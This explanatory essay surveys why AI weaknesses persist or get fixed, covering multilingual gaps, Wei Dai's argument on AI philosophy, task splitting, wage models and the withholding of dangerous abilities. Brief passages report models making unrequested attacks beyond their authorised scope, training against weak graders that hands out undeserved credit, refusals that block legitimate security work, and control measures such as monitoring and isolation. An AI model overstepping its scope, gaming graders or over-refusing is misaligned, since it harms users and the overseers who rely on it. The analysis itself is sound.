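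Agents' performance drops even more outside English than the exam scores suggest. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested seven agents on tasks that require several tools, machine-translated into ten languages. Success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English, even though each agent had three attempts at every task. The agents struggled mostly with coordinating the tools rather than with calculation. The researchers found translation faults in only 6.4% of task-language pairs and attributed just over half of the gap to the models themselves. Larger models did not have smaller gaps, which is evidence against the idea that scale alone will close them.

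### Transfer, targeted data and who paid

OpenAI's results from 2024 help separate general progress from work on particular languages. For the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI tested several models on school science questions translated into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | English | Average of the five African languages | Gap (points) |
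|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 29.7% | 50.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 40.3% | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 73.8% | 21.0 |

GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, but the average gap barely changed. Scores rose by about 21 points in Swahili and Amharic but by less than 5 in each of the other three languages. GPT-4o then more than halved the gap, while its English score rose modestly. Even GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, averaged 51.9% in the African languages, well above GPT-4. Something more specific than size or general ability must have changed, most likely the amount or quality of training text in these languages.

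Robot models provide similar evidence. *Beyond English* (2026) examined models that control a simulated robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers build these on top of existing models that handle images and text. Some robot models did little better with instructions in other languages than with no instruction at all. Others did better, depending on which languages the underlying model had learned. Learning to act on English instructions was therefore not enough for a robot model to follow the same instructions in another language.

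Transfer must still explain part of the improvement on MMLU. Yoruba text covers only a fraction of the law, medicine and physics in the exam, so a model that does almost as well in Yoruba as in English must be applying knowledge it learned mainly in other languages. Most likely, extra data taught the models the language and transfer supplied the subject knowledge. Outsiders can't check how much each contributed. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix that includes text generated by other models.

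Model-generated text makes it cheaper to improve AI performance in a small language. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) describes a conventional translation system trained on Yoruba–English examples that Claude produced. The system matched or beat strong competitors, including Google Translate, but it may also learn any errors in Claude's Yoruba.

Developers can also improve a model's performance in many languages at once. If one project improved 40 languages for $4.7 million, the earlier high estimate for a repair, it would cost about $118,000 per language. At an 85% gross margin, it would break even at about $138,000 of revenue from each. This example is hypothetical, but languages do share methods and tests, unlike most unrelated skills.

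Others have done part of the work. OpenAI published a version of MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages, and Anthropic used it to test its own models. For the African languages, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and language experts and released the tests publicly. Governments and volunteers have also helped. In 2023, Iceland's government worked with OpenAI on GPT-4's Icelandic, and volunteers corrected the model's answers. Safety teams have their own reason to care, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in a language its developer has neglected. The 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's report on the new model, was the company's first to include the gap between English and several low-resource languages.

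### Bad hands and bad philosophy

The case of small languages suggests that a weakness can shrink even when fixing it brings in little revenue, if somebody can measure it and produce data. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks philosophical reasoning may lack both advantages. His *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, published by January 2024, starts from a well-known flaw in the image generators of the time, which could produce beautiful landscapes but often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs.

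Some readers objected that people are simply more sensitive to errors in hands than in landscapes. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right. The models' errors in hands therefore reflected a real difference between their capability profile and that of people.

Dai expected developers to fix hands eventually, and models have since become much better at them. His comparison concerns what made a repair possible:

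| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples are scarce in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| The subject is a small share of the data | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly make more good examples | Yes | No |
| People understand the principles involved | Yes | No |
| People can easily recognise a bad result | Yes | No |

Philosophy is difficult for AI for the same reasons that drawing hands was difficult for image generators for a while, but it lacks the features that made hands fixable. Dai complained that more people were visibly working on AI's ability to draw hands than on its ability to do philosophy.

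Dai worries about this because advanced AI may raise questions that science alone can't answer, such as what a society should value over the very long term. If AI speeds up technology much more than philosophy, people may gain the power to make their current values permanent before they have examined them properly. He also fears that AI systems will become very persuasive and that people won't know how to resist bad philosophical arguments.

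His argument depends on four premises, although he does not set them out this way:

1. Philosophical reasoning is separate enough from other abilities to fall behind them.
2. General progress will not raise it to an adequate level.
3. Customers and developers may fail to notice that it is poor.
4. Nobody can grade it well enough to train it directly.

A repair is needed only if general progress doesn't produce the skill. In that case, someone has to notice the problem and be able to tell whether a repair worked. Dai is unsure of several of these premises. He told one critic that he was "pretty uncertain" about many of the details, and that this left a lot of room for risk.

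### Whether philosophy is a separate ability

Dai drew part of his evidence from people, observing in a later discussion that the best scientists, managers and politicians tend not to be the best philosophers. But he acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because a person who spends ten years on physics has less time for philosophy, while an AI system can learn an additional subject much more easily.

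He suspects that philosophical reasoning is a slow, general method for problems that have no faster one. Mathematics and engineering have developed specialised methods, and the questions left over have stayed in philosophy. If so, a model could be excellent at the specialised methods but poor at the general one. A critic might reply that good programmers and scientists need the same skills as philosophers, such as reasoning precisely, noticing their own confusion and turning it into a useful question.

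The answer also depends on what philosophy is for. One view, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that philosophy should clarify language rather than build theories. Language models already do much of this when they edit and criticise people's writing, a service customers pay for. On this view, philosophy would barely count as a weakness with few customers.

One reader who discussed the subject with Dai's supporters divided philosophical competence into a weak and a strong form. Weak competence means reasoning well about complicated questions that have factual answers but that nobody can test yet. Strong competence also covers questions that observation may never settle, such as whether moral truths exist. The distinction helps because weak competence is commercially useful, such as for planning a company's research over ten years, and is much more likely than strong competence to overlap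 with skills that developers already train.

### Whether general progress would bring it

Very capable systems might be good at philosophy by default, as the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?*. The writer, then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, compares AI training with human evolution. Evolution favoured a broad ability to reason, which let humans do philosophy even though solving philosophical puzzles had not helped their ancestors have more children. Training might have the same effect on AI, especially if developers also aim for clear thinking about important subjects.

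The comparison suggests that broad transfer is possible, but it doesn't show how good the result would be. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that better reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent. A system that began with mistaken moral intuitions could end up with a consistent but mistaken theory. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates and somewhat worse than doctoral students, but this is one reader's impression rather than a test result.

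Another commenter, who finds Dai persuasive, puts the chance that superintelligent AI would be philosophically competent by default at 30% or 40%, assuming developers have succeeded in making the AI try to do what its users want. "Competent" here means that the AI would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a more hopeful-sounding figure of about 60%, but for the different claim that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The two estimates are compatible, since a project can be possible without happening by itself.

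The commenter's main evidence was o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, which improved greatly on subjects with clear answers, such as calculus and chemistry, but hardly at all on free-form writing. That model is now old. The later experiment by Yin and colleagues on mathematics and conversation suggests a similar pattern, but neither result directly concerns philosophy.

The case for improvement by default is better for weak competence, because developers can test it on questions whose answers they know but the model doesn't, while strong competence has no equivalent test. For example, developers might give a model only the evidence available to geologists in 1920 and ask whether continents move. Methods that do well on many such questions would also help with problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

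### Whether anyone would notice

One commenter on Dai's post thought the problem would largely resolve itself, because people would see that an AI was bad at philosophy and refuse to trust it with philosophical decisions, just as nobody would hire an AI mathematician known to be bad at mathematics.

This reply is strongest when the incompetence is obvious. Dai is more worried about a system that seems to have improved but hasn't, or hasn't improved enough. In an earlier discussion he said that almost nobody yet trusted AI to do philosophy, and that it might be hard to change people's minds once they started to trust it.

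That description may already be out of date. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Kaufman, who describes a year of online discussion about academics embracing AI in their research. Philosophers are the most likely to catch subtle errors, so their use of AI could expose weaknesses, but their enthusiasm could also lead everyone else to trust the systems too much. Finding out which effect is stronger would require comparing the philosophers' judgement of AI-written arguments with an independent standard.

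#### Legible and illegible problems

In November 2025, Dai gave a more general account of which problems decision-makers notice in *legible vs illegible ai safety problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see or understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or to let others release one, while such a problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the system with the problem still in it. Dai treats this distinction as a simplification, since legibility is a matter of degree.

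On this account, leaders respond only to legible problems, such as a model that helps with terrorism, because they can act only on the information they have. Dai was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, since most readers would not recognise them as problems. He later said that AI's philosophical competence was still largely illegible, and neglected for that reason.

The release of GPT-6 Astra partly fits Dai's account of legible problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. The problem led to safeguards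 and delays, but OpenAI still released the model, so Dai's account needs some softening even for problems that everyone can see.

The claim about philosophical reasoning is harder to confirm. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests of programming, mathematics, legal work, healthcare and two multilingual exams, but none named for philosophy. If Anthropic doesn't measure philosophical reasoning, a score for it can't affect the decision to release a model. But the company may test it privately or under another name.

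Dai concludes from this distinction that work on very legible safety problems could have little value or even do harm. If solving such a problem removes an obstacle to release, advanced AI arrives sooner and people have less time to deal with illegible problems. Dai also argues that making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

In a partial answer that Dai restates, the safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that work on today's visible problems may build the knowledge needed for more obscure ones later. Other critics doubt that a lack of understanding is the main obstacle, because a company under pressure from investors and competitors might release a system even after its leaders had fully understood a serious flaw. Dai accepts that this may be true in some cases. If it is true in most, making philosophical incompetence visible would achieve much less than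 he hopes.

### Whether anyone could grade it

Almost anyone can see at a glance whether a hand in a picture looks right, and most people will agree. A commenter on Dai's post noted that philosophy has no comparable check. Good philosophy may exist and be recognisable to experts but slow to collect, much like good Yoruba text. Or people may have no reliable way to tell good philosophy from bad, in which case collecting more wouldn't help and training would be nearly impossible. Dai is unsure which is true.

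Disagreement between philosophical traditions makes expert grading less reliable. An admirer of Jacques Derrida and a philosopher who values formal logic might each think the other's ideal answer is terrible. A developer that hired philosophers from only one tradition would get a model that pleased philosophers in that tradition.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests a way to grade philosophical work without first agreeing on the answers. Human philosophers would score an AI on the quality of its reasoning, whatever its conclusion, and developers would train it to score higher. The improved AI would then help assess its successor, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write, as readers can recognise a great novel they couldn't have written.

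This plan may not work over many rounds. In the Scale AI experiments, a model trained against a weak grader increasingly received credit it did not deserve, and in this plan every grader would be weaker than the model it trains. The plan could also produce one system that excels at Kantian reasoning and another that excels at utilitarian reasoning, with no agreement between them. Bentham's Bulldog would look for conclusions that differently trained systems share, but those systems may agree because they learned the same mistakes from much of the same human writing.

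Bentham's Bulldog credits Carl Shulman with a proposal that doesn't require grading philosophical answers. Developers would train several AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. The method could fail if good forecasting and good ethics require different ways of reasoning, and nobody could detect that failure from the ethical answers.

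These are proposals rather than results. The nearest experiments are the medical rubric experiments described earlier, in which small models got better at answering questions with no single correct answer. Philosophers writing a rubric for moral dilemmas would have nothing like the record of earlier patients' outcomes that physicians can draw on when they write one for treating a headache.

The commenter who expected people to notice bad philosophy also asked why philosophy deserved special attention, when an AI could just as easily produce bad economic policies that look good. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy. Better general methods for grading hard-to-check work would help with both problems, so the disagreement affects priorities more than research methods.

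### Reasons to attempt a repair without customers

People may have reasons besides revenue to improve AI's philosophical reasoning. In the journal *Metaphilosophy*, Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that philosophers have at least a provisional duty to help develop AI for their subject. Safety teams have another reason, because companies increasingly use AI to research how to control AI, and some of that work is hard to check. Forethought supports research on the question, and Dai wrote about legibility after learning that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment.

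Dai has suggested that funders pay for work on philosophical reasoning in AI, and that researchers train a model specifically for it to see how good it gets. He also proposed training a second model purely to persuade, then using the difference between the two to remove persuasive tricks from the philosophical one. A university or a small charity could afford to try both ideas on an open model.

Yet Dai is quite worried about trying to make AI better at philosophy. The skills that make a good philosopher may also make an AI more capable in general, which would bring the dangers closer. There might not be enough time to do the work. And it is much easier to make a model sound philosophically competent than to make it competent, which could give people false confidence. He therefore prefers pausing AI development, and regards improving AI's philosophy as part of a second-best plan. He thinks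 people will have to solve the problem eventually, preferably after they have learned more about how philosophical reasoning works.

One commenter saw less urgency, arguing that later AI systems will be able to produce a lot of good philosophy if they have a reason to, so for now people only need to keep control and leave that option open. Dai fears that someone will make an irreversible choice before then.

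Anyone who does want to start soon faces practical obstacles. A supporter of Dai's pointed out that the field had no research agenda divided into manageable problems and no training programme where newcomers could find a mentor, and that money and prestige drew people towards experimental safety work. By comparison, a funder can describe the translation of an exam into Yoruba in a sentence and check it when it is finished.

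## Reasons to leave a weakness in place or work around it

Dai prefers pausing AI development to rushing to make AI better at philosophy. Few people would support a pause because AI handles invoices or slide decks badly, but fixing even these weaknesses can be the wrong response. A workaround may cost less than retraining the model. A fix can also lower workers' pay or give an AI system an ability that makes it more dangerous.

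### Sending the weak step elsewhere

Coey describes a firm that can choose who does each step of a job. The steps' success rates multiply, as in the earlier insurance example. If the firm can split the job cheaply, it gives each step to whoever does it better. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Step | AI | Person | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | 99% | 80% | 99% |
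| Drafting a reply | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Deciding on exceptions | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Whole job | 38% | 65% | 89% |

When a person handles the exceptions, the AI and the person together do much better than either alone. The AI's weakness no longer affects quality, and the firm pays only for the time the person spends on exceptions.

This also makes a repair less valuable. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 of these jobs a year and each success is worth $20. If the AI did everything, raising its success rate on exceptions to 95% would be worth about $103,000 a year. If a person already handles that step for $2 a job, the same repair saves only $20,000. To recover the cost of a $4.7 million repair, the high estimate from earlier, a developer would need 235 customers like this one instead of 46, each paying its full gain for a year.

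Whether a workaround is cheaper overall depends on how often people use it. At $2 each, $4.7 million pays for 2.35 million handovers, and a rare exception in one industry may never need that many. But customers pay for the handovers and the developer pays for the repair, so a repair that would save customers money in total may never happen if the developer can't charge them enough for it.

Software can often make up for a weakness much more cheaply than a person can. A calculator costs almost nothing to use, so customers gain little if a developer trains a model to multiply without one. A second model with different weaknesses also helps. For example, a product built on a Claude model could pass chess puzzles to GPT-5.2, which did much better on them in the results described earlier.

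Working around a weakness this way requires knowing when the AI should hand over to a person. Coey points out that an AI that could predict when to use AI would be economically valuable. If the AI in the table passed only half of the exceptions, chosen at random, to the person, the whole job would succeed 63% of the time, slightly less often than if the person worked alone.

Some jobs are also hard to split. If nobody can separate drafting the reply from deciding on exceptions, the person has to do both, and the success rate falls from 89% to 80%. Coey expects firms to respond by making jobs easier to divide and building new sequences of tasks in which AI is strong at every step. For example, an insurer might replace a free-text claim form with a fixed list of causes so that fewer exceptions arise. The weakness then matters less to that firm, although the model hasn't changed.

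A firm may not need a workaround if the system can easily retry the task. Coey gives the example of searching for a proof that software can check, where one success is enough.

### The last tenth of a job

Giving people the steps that AI does badly changes their jobs. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* examines when this would happen and when firms would employ fewer people instead.

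Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of the work on each legal case. If lawyers spend as long as before on the remaining tenth, each can handle ten times as many cases. They all keep their jobs only if demand grows tenfold. If demand only triples, 30% as many lawyers can meet it.

Lawyers might instead spend more time on the work that remains in each case. In Gans's work with Goldfarb, this attention improves the quality of the step that humans still do, which can make that step more valuable. For example, a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans has more time for difficult diagnoses.

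This weakens the case for repair because the repaired model has to compete with a person who now does the step better. But if that person's pay rises, replacing them saves more money, which strengthens the case. Gans says the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

Firms may also reorganise jobs around the weakness. If AI reads a hospital's scans, the hospital could have one person both advise doctors and supervise the AI, or hire a specialist for each task. Fixing the weakness would then probably be worth less to the hospital, because it might have to reorganise again to benefit fully.

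### Brynjolfsson's case for machines that differ from people

Workers can keep their jobs when AI does a step of the work badly, and some economists think society should prefer AI that leaves people a role. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that developers put too much effort into imitating human abilities. He distinguishes automation, in which machines take over what workers do, from augmentation, in which machines help people do things they could not do before.

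Brynjolfsson's main concern is bargaining power. Workers who have knowledge their employer can't get elsewhere can demand good pay and a say in decisions. Once a machine has the same knowledge, its owner can copy that knowledge, and the workers lose their bargaining power. Governments could still share out the wealth, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to insist on it. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they could pass for human.

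Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation produces less value. Suppose engineers in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their time, including herding, pottery and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but not modern medicine. Most economic value created since then has come from new goods and services, and he cites an estimate that 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

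Markets may nevertheless favour imitating human abilities. Researchers find these abilities convenient targets because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. For managers, giving one worker's task to a machine is easier than redesigning a business, and the savings are easier to measure. Neither group bears all of the harm when job losses hurt a community.

Brynjolfsson accepts that automation can also bring large benefits, and his essay predates ChatGPT. His argument applies only to weaknesses that leave workers with something valuable to contribute, which excludes failures like the car-wash question, since nobody is paid to answer it. Even when the argument applies, fixing the weakness might help workers by saving them time, so the effect depends on how people and machines work together.

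### When a repair lowers wages

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which every problem requires two kinds of knowledge, such as technical and social. Solving a problem alone requires enough of both. Machines have more of one kind, and people have more of the other.

A person or a machine tries a problem first and asks the other for help if stuck. Neither can tell beforehand whether the other could solve it. Machines are plentiful and human time is scarce, so firms compete for people. A person's wage therefore equals everything a team produces beyond what its machines would earn working alone.

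The effect of fixing a weakness depends on whether two collaborators can combine partial solutions. They can if communication is superadditive, so it is enough for one to have the technical knowledge and the other the social knowledge. With additive communication, a helper is useful only if they could solve the whole problem alone.

| Improvement in AI | Wages with additive communication | Wages with superadditive communication |
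|---|---|---|
| Where it is already strong | Rise | Rise |
| Where it is weak | Rise or fall | Fall |

These results apply while people and machines work together and AI remains weaker than people in one kind of knowledge. With additive communication, fixing that weakness raises wages if AI is far enough ahead of people in the other kind.

#### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the two difficulties of each problem are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowledge of 0.8 is then enough for 80% of problems, as far as that kind of knowledge is concerned. People have knowledge of (0.8, 0.3) and machines have (0.2, 0.9). The chances of solving a problem are:

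- Person alone: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Machine alone: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Together, with superadditive communication: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Machines try the problems first, and each request for help takes half a unit of a person's time. A person working alone would spend a full unit on each problem. The wage is:

(joint success − machine success) ÷ (0.5 × machine failure) = (0.72 − 0.18) ÷ (0.5 × 0.82) = 1.32

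The top line is the extra success from having a person available to help. The bottom line is the time each machine requires from that person. At 0.41 units per machine, one person can support about 2.4 machines. The person earns more than five times the 0.24 they would earn alone.

Now suppose a developer raises the machine's weak side from 0.2 to 0.5. The machine's success rate alone rises to 0.45, but the joint rate stays at 0.72 because the person is still better at that kind of knowledge. The wage becomes:

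(0.72 − 0.45) ÷ (0.5 × 0.55) = 0.98

The repair cuts the wage by about a quarter, because the machine can now solve some problems without a person's help. It also raises the earnings per machine from 0.18 to 0.45. In this example, the best machine for workers would have none of the first kind of knowledge and all of the second, which would give a wage of 1.6. Ide and Talamàs prove more generally that a deliberately uneven AI maximises wages when communication is superadditive and people are strong enough in one kind of knowledge.

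With additive communication, the same repair would lower the wage from 0.44 to 0.37. But if people's knowledge of the second kind were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the repair would raise the wage from 0.16 to 0.27. People would then earn most by trying problems first and asking machines for help, so a better machine would make them more productive.

#### How a repair can save people's time

In a July 2026 revision of the paper, Ide and Talamàs put more emphasis on cases where workers gain. They change the model so that helping with a problem takes as long as trying a new one. The wage then equals the share of the problems machines pass on that a person can help solve.

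Suppose machines solve 40 of 100 problems and pass the other 60 to people, who can solve 20 of them. The wage is 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33. A repair then lets machines solve 8 of those 20 and 24 of the 40 that neither machines nor people could solve. People now receive 28 problems and solve 12. Fewer problems require a person, but the wage rises to 12 ÷ 28 = 0.43 because people spend less time on problems they can't solve.

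This gain is impossible if people and machines can fully combine their knowledge, because the repair then removes only problems they were already solving together. Real teams can probably combine some of their knowledge but not all of it. The paper quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools have been very bad at producing partial progress, which suggests that combining knowledge is still difficult, at least in his field. Nobody has measured how well people and machines do this across the economy, so the model can't yet show which repairs would lower wages.

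The model also leaves out several things that affect wages:

- **Differences between workers.** All people have the same knowledge, so the model can't show who gains and who loses.
- **Learning.** Workers can't acquire new skills in response to better AI.
- **Demand and new work.** The price of output is fixed, so cheaper services can't attract more customers. New occupations, which are central to Brynjolfsson's argument, don't appear either.
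- **A shortage of computing power.** If machines are scarce, the gains from working together go to their owners instead of to workers.

Even if a repair lowers wages, developers have no commercial reason to avoid it. In the January version of the model, better AI always raises total output and the income of machine owners. A developer that chose not to fix a weakness, despite the profit in doing so, to protect workers would also risk losing customers to a competitor. The argument is therefore more relevant to governments, which can use taxes or research funding to change what developers find profitable.

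### Withholding dangerous abilities

Developers hold back some abilities that could help people cause serious harm. They can try to keep an ability out of a model by removing the relevant training data, or train the model to refuse certain requests. The two can look alike to a user, but a model trained to refuse may still have the ability.

#### Removing the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used models of 6.9 billion parameters to test data removal as a way to protect models that anyone can download and alter. They listed terms associated with biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining collection. A less strict version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents in a later stage of training. The filtering took less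 than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and scored at about chance level on a version without answer choices. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed subject. The models were still substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within several hundred steps.

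The test used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it doesn't directly measure whether someone could misuse the models. The filtered models could also still use relevant information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool might supply the knowledge that filtering had removed. Filtering also doesn't protect every kind of model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that further training could cheaply restore the lost performance of specialised biology models.

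General progress may not close a gap that developers create by filtering training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless test case and found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in the other subjects tested. This is evidence that scale alone does not close every gap, although these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

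#### Refusing the request

OpenAI uses refusal in a commercial product, GPT-6 Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the broadly released version can review code for security flaws and write patches, but it refuses more advanced requests, such as creating a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI offers fuller access to a small group of testers and plans to extend it through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

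Refusals can be a misleading measure of ability, as with earlier OpenAI models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often, responded to 95%. Without OpenAI's external safeguards, Sol still responded to only 2%, so most of its refusals came from its training.

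These are response rates, so they include any wrong answers. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to perform better on certain tasks, so the two models probably differed in skill as well. The same is true of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI claimed in its announcement that the model outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

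A public test of Astra would therefore show what ordinary customers can get from it, but could greatly understate what the model can do. If the model has an ability but refuses to use it, OpenAI can make that ability available by changing who has access or by training the model to refuse less. If the model lacks the ability, the developer has to supply the missing knowledge through training, a tool or the prompt.

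A developer that restricts an ability can still earn revenue from it by selling it to vetted customers. But refusals also affect people with legitimate reasons to ask. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity by mistake. Some security researchers say the limits on one tier of Daybreak put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

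## What happened to well-known weaknesses

Some weaknesses have been well known for long enough that later results show what happened to them. The table lists eight, each with an early result and the latest one found. For several, nobody measured the problem the same way twice, so the only evidence is a description.

| Weakness | Known by | Early result | Latest result found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in words | 2024 | Wrong number of r's in "strawberry" | That question fixed; no score |
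| Hands in generated images | January 2024 | Often six fingers or two thumbs | Much better; no score |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | May 2025 | 3.0% | 95.0% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |
| Reading analogue clocks | 2025 | 13.3% | 50.6% (March 2026) |
| Counting line crossings | 2024 | Trouble telling one crossing from two | None |
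| Running a small shop | 2025 | Sold some goods at a loss | Still cited as a weakness in late 2025 |
| Keeping within authorised scope | 2026 | Unrequested attack in 6.3% of test runs | 29.2% for a newer model (September 2026) |

### Letters and fingers

Karpathy noted that developers have patched the "strawberry" error, but they may not have used the counting tool mentioned earlier. They could have added spelling exercises to the training data. The model could also spell the word out letter by letter before counting, which gives it a separate token for each letter. A model that reasons step by step may do this without special training in spelling. The fix may therefore have come from targeted work, a workaround or general progress.

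Hardly anyone pays for a model to count letters, but everyone could see that models were wrong about how many r's are in "strawberry". A developer whose model fails in a widely shared screenshot has a reason to fix the problem even if no customer leaves. Commercial incentives can therefore explain why developers worked on this weakness only if those incentives include avoiding public embarrassment.

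Badly drawn hands mattered more to customers, since an advertiser can't use a picture of someone with six fingers. Wei Dai also used them as an example of an easily fixed flaw.

Image generators still make a similar mistake with the hands of clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four older generators on drawing clocks that show particular times. Fewer than 1% of the pictures had both hands within 6° of the right position, which is one minute for the minute hand and twelve for the hour hand. Newer generators often draw 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. It appeared on 48% of the readable clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Google's Nano Banana, whatever time the researchers requested.

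Güzelant and colleagues then repaired the fault in a small, old image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 10,406 pictures of clocks with known times. When they trained it on these pictures with the time written in words, accuracy stayed below 1%. They then gave it the angle of each hand. At 7:15, for example, the minute hand is at 90° and the hour hand at 217.5°. They converted each angle to its sine and cosine, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as plain numbers. With this change and some other training methods, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks.

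The model needed the time in a form it could use, much as a language model needs individual letters to count them. The pictures were the same in both cases, so a shortage of examples was not the main obstacle, and a developer who only bought more clock pictures would probably have wasted the money.

### ARC-AGI and the effect of the harness

The ARC-AGI tests come from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tasks most people can do and AI systems can't. ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the visual puzzles described earlier, appeared in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it that May. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra.

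No company buys solutions to the coloured-grid puzzles in the ARC benchmark, but developers publish their ARC scores when they release a model, so a low score is embarrassing. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all improved on ARC within a short time. Either better general reasoning or training on similar puzzles at all three companies would explain this.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, offers a partial check. Released in March 2026, it consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as testing how a system copes with novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. People can solve all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The best score at the time was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

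This shows that near-perfect results on one test of abstract reasoning were a poor predictor of results on the next. It doesn't prove that the earlier scores came from memorised puzzles. Unlike a puzzle, a game requires exploration and a long series of moves, so a model could be good at inferring rules from examples and still fail.

The new gap then closed quickly. ARC Prize measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published two very different scores for Astra on the same day:

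- **62.7%** with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. ARC Prize treats this as the figure to compare with other models.
- **99.9%** with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context window.

Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the 33-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the comparable figure. Astra solved nearly everything with better context management, so its remaining failures on the Standard harness probably come mostly from losing track of a long game rather than failing to work out the rules.

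The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, but a customer whose product manages context in the same way may get something closer to 99.9%. OpenAI cited the higher result when it said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 scores also depend on the software around the model. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at its extra-high reasoning setting and 72.9% with an added refinement procedure.

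### Clocks, gauges and crossing lines

ClockBench, created by Alek Safar, tests whether models can read 180 unusual analogue clocks. At its launch in 2025, the best of 11 models was right 13.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026 the best model had reached 50.6%. Stanford HAI reports that when models got the time wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, while people's was three minutes.

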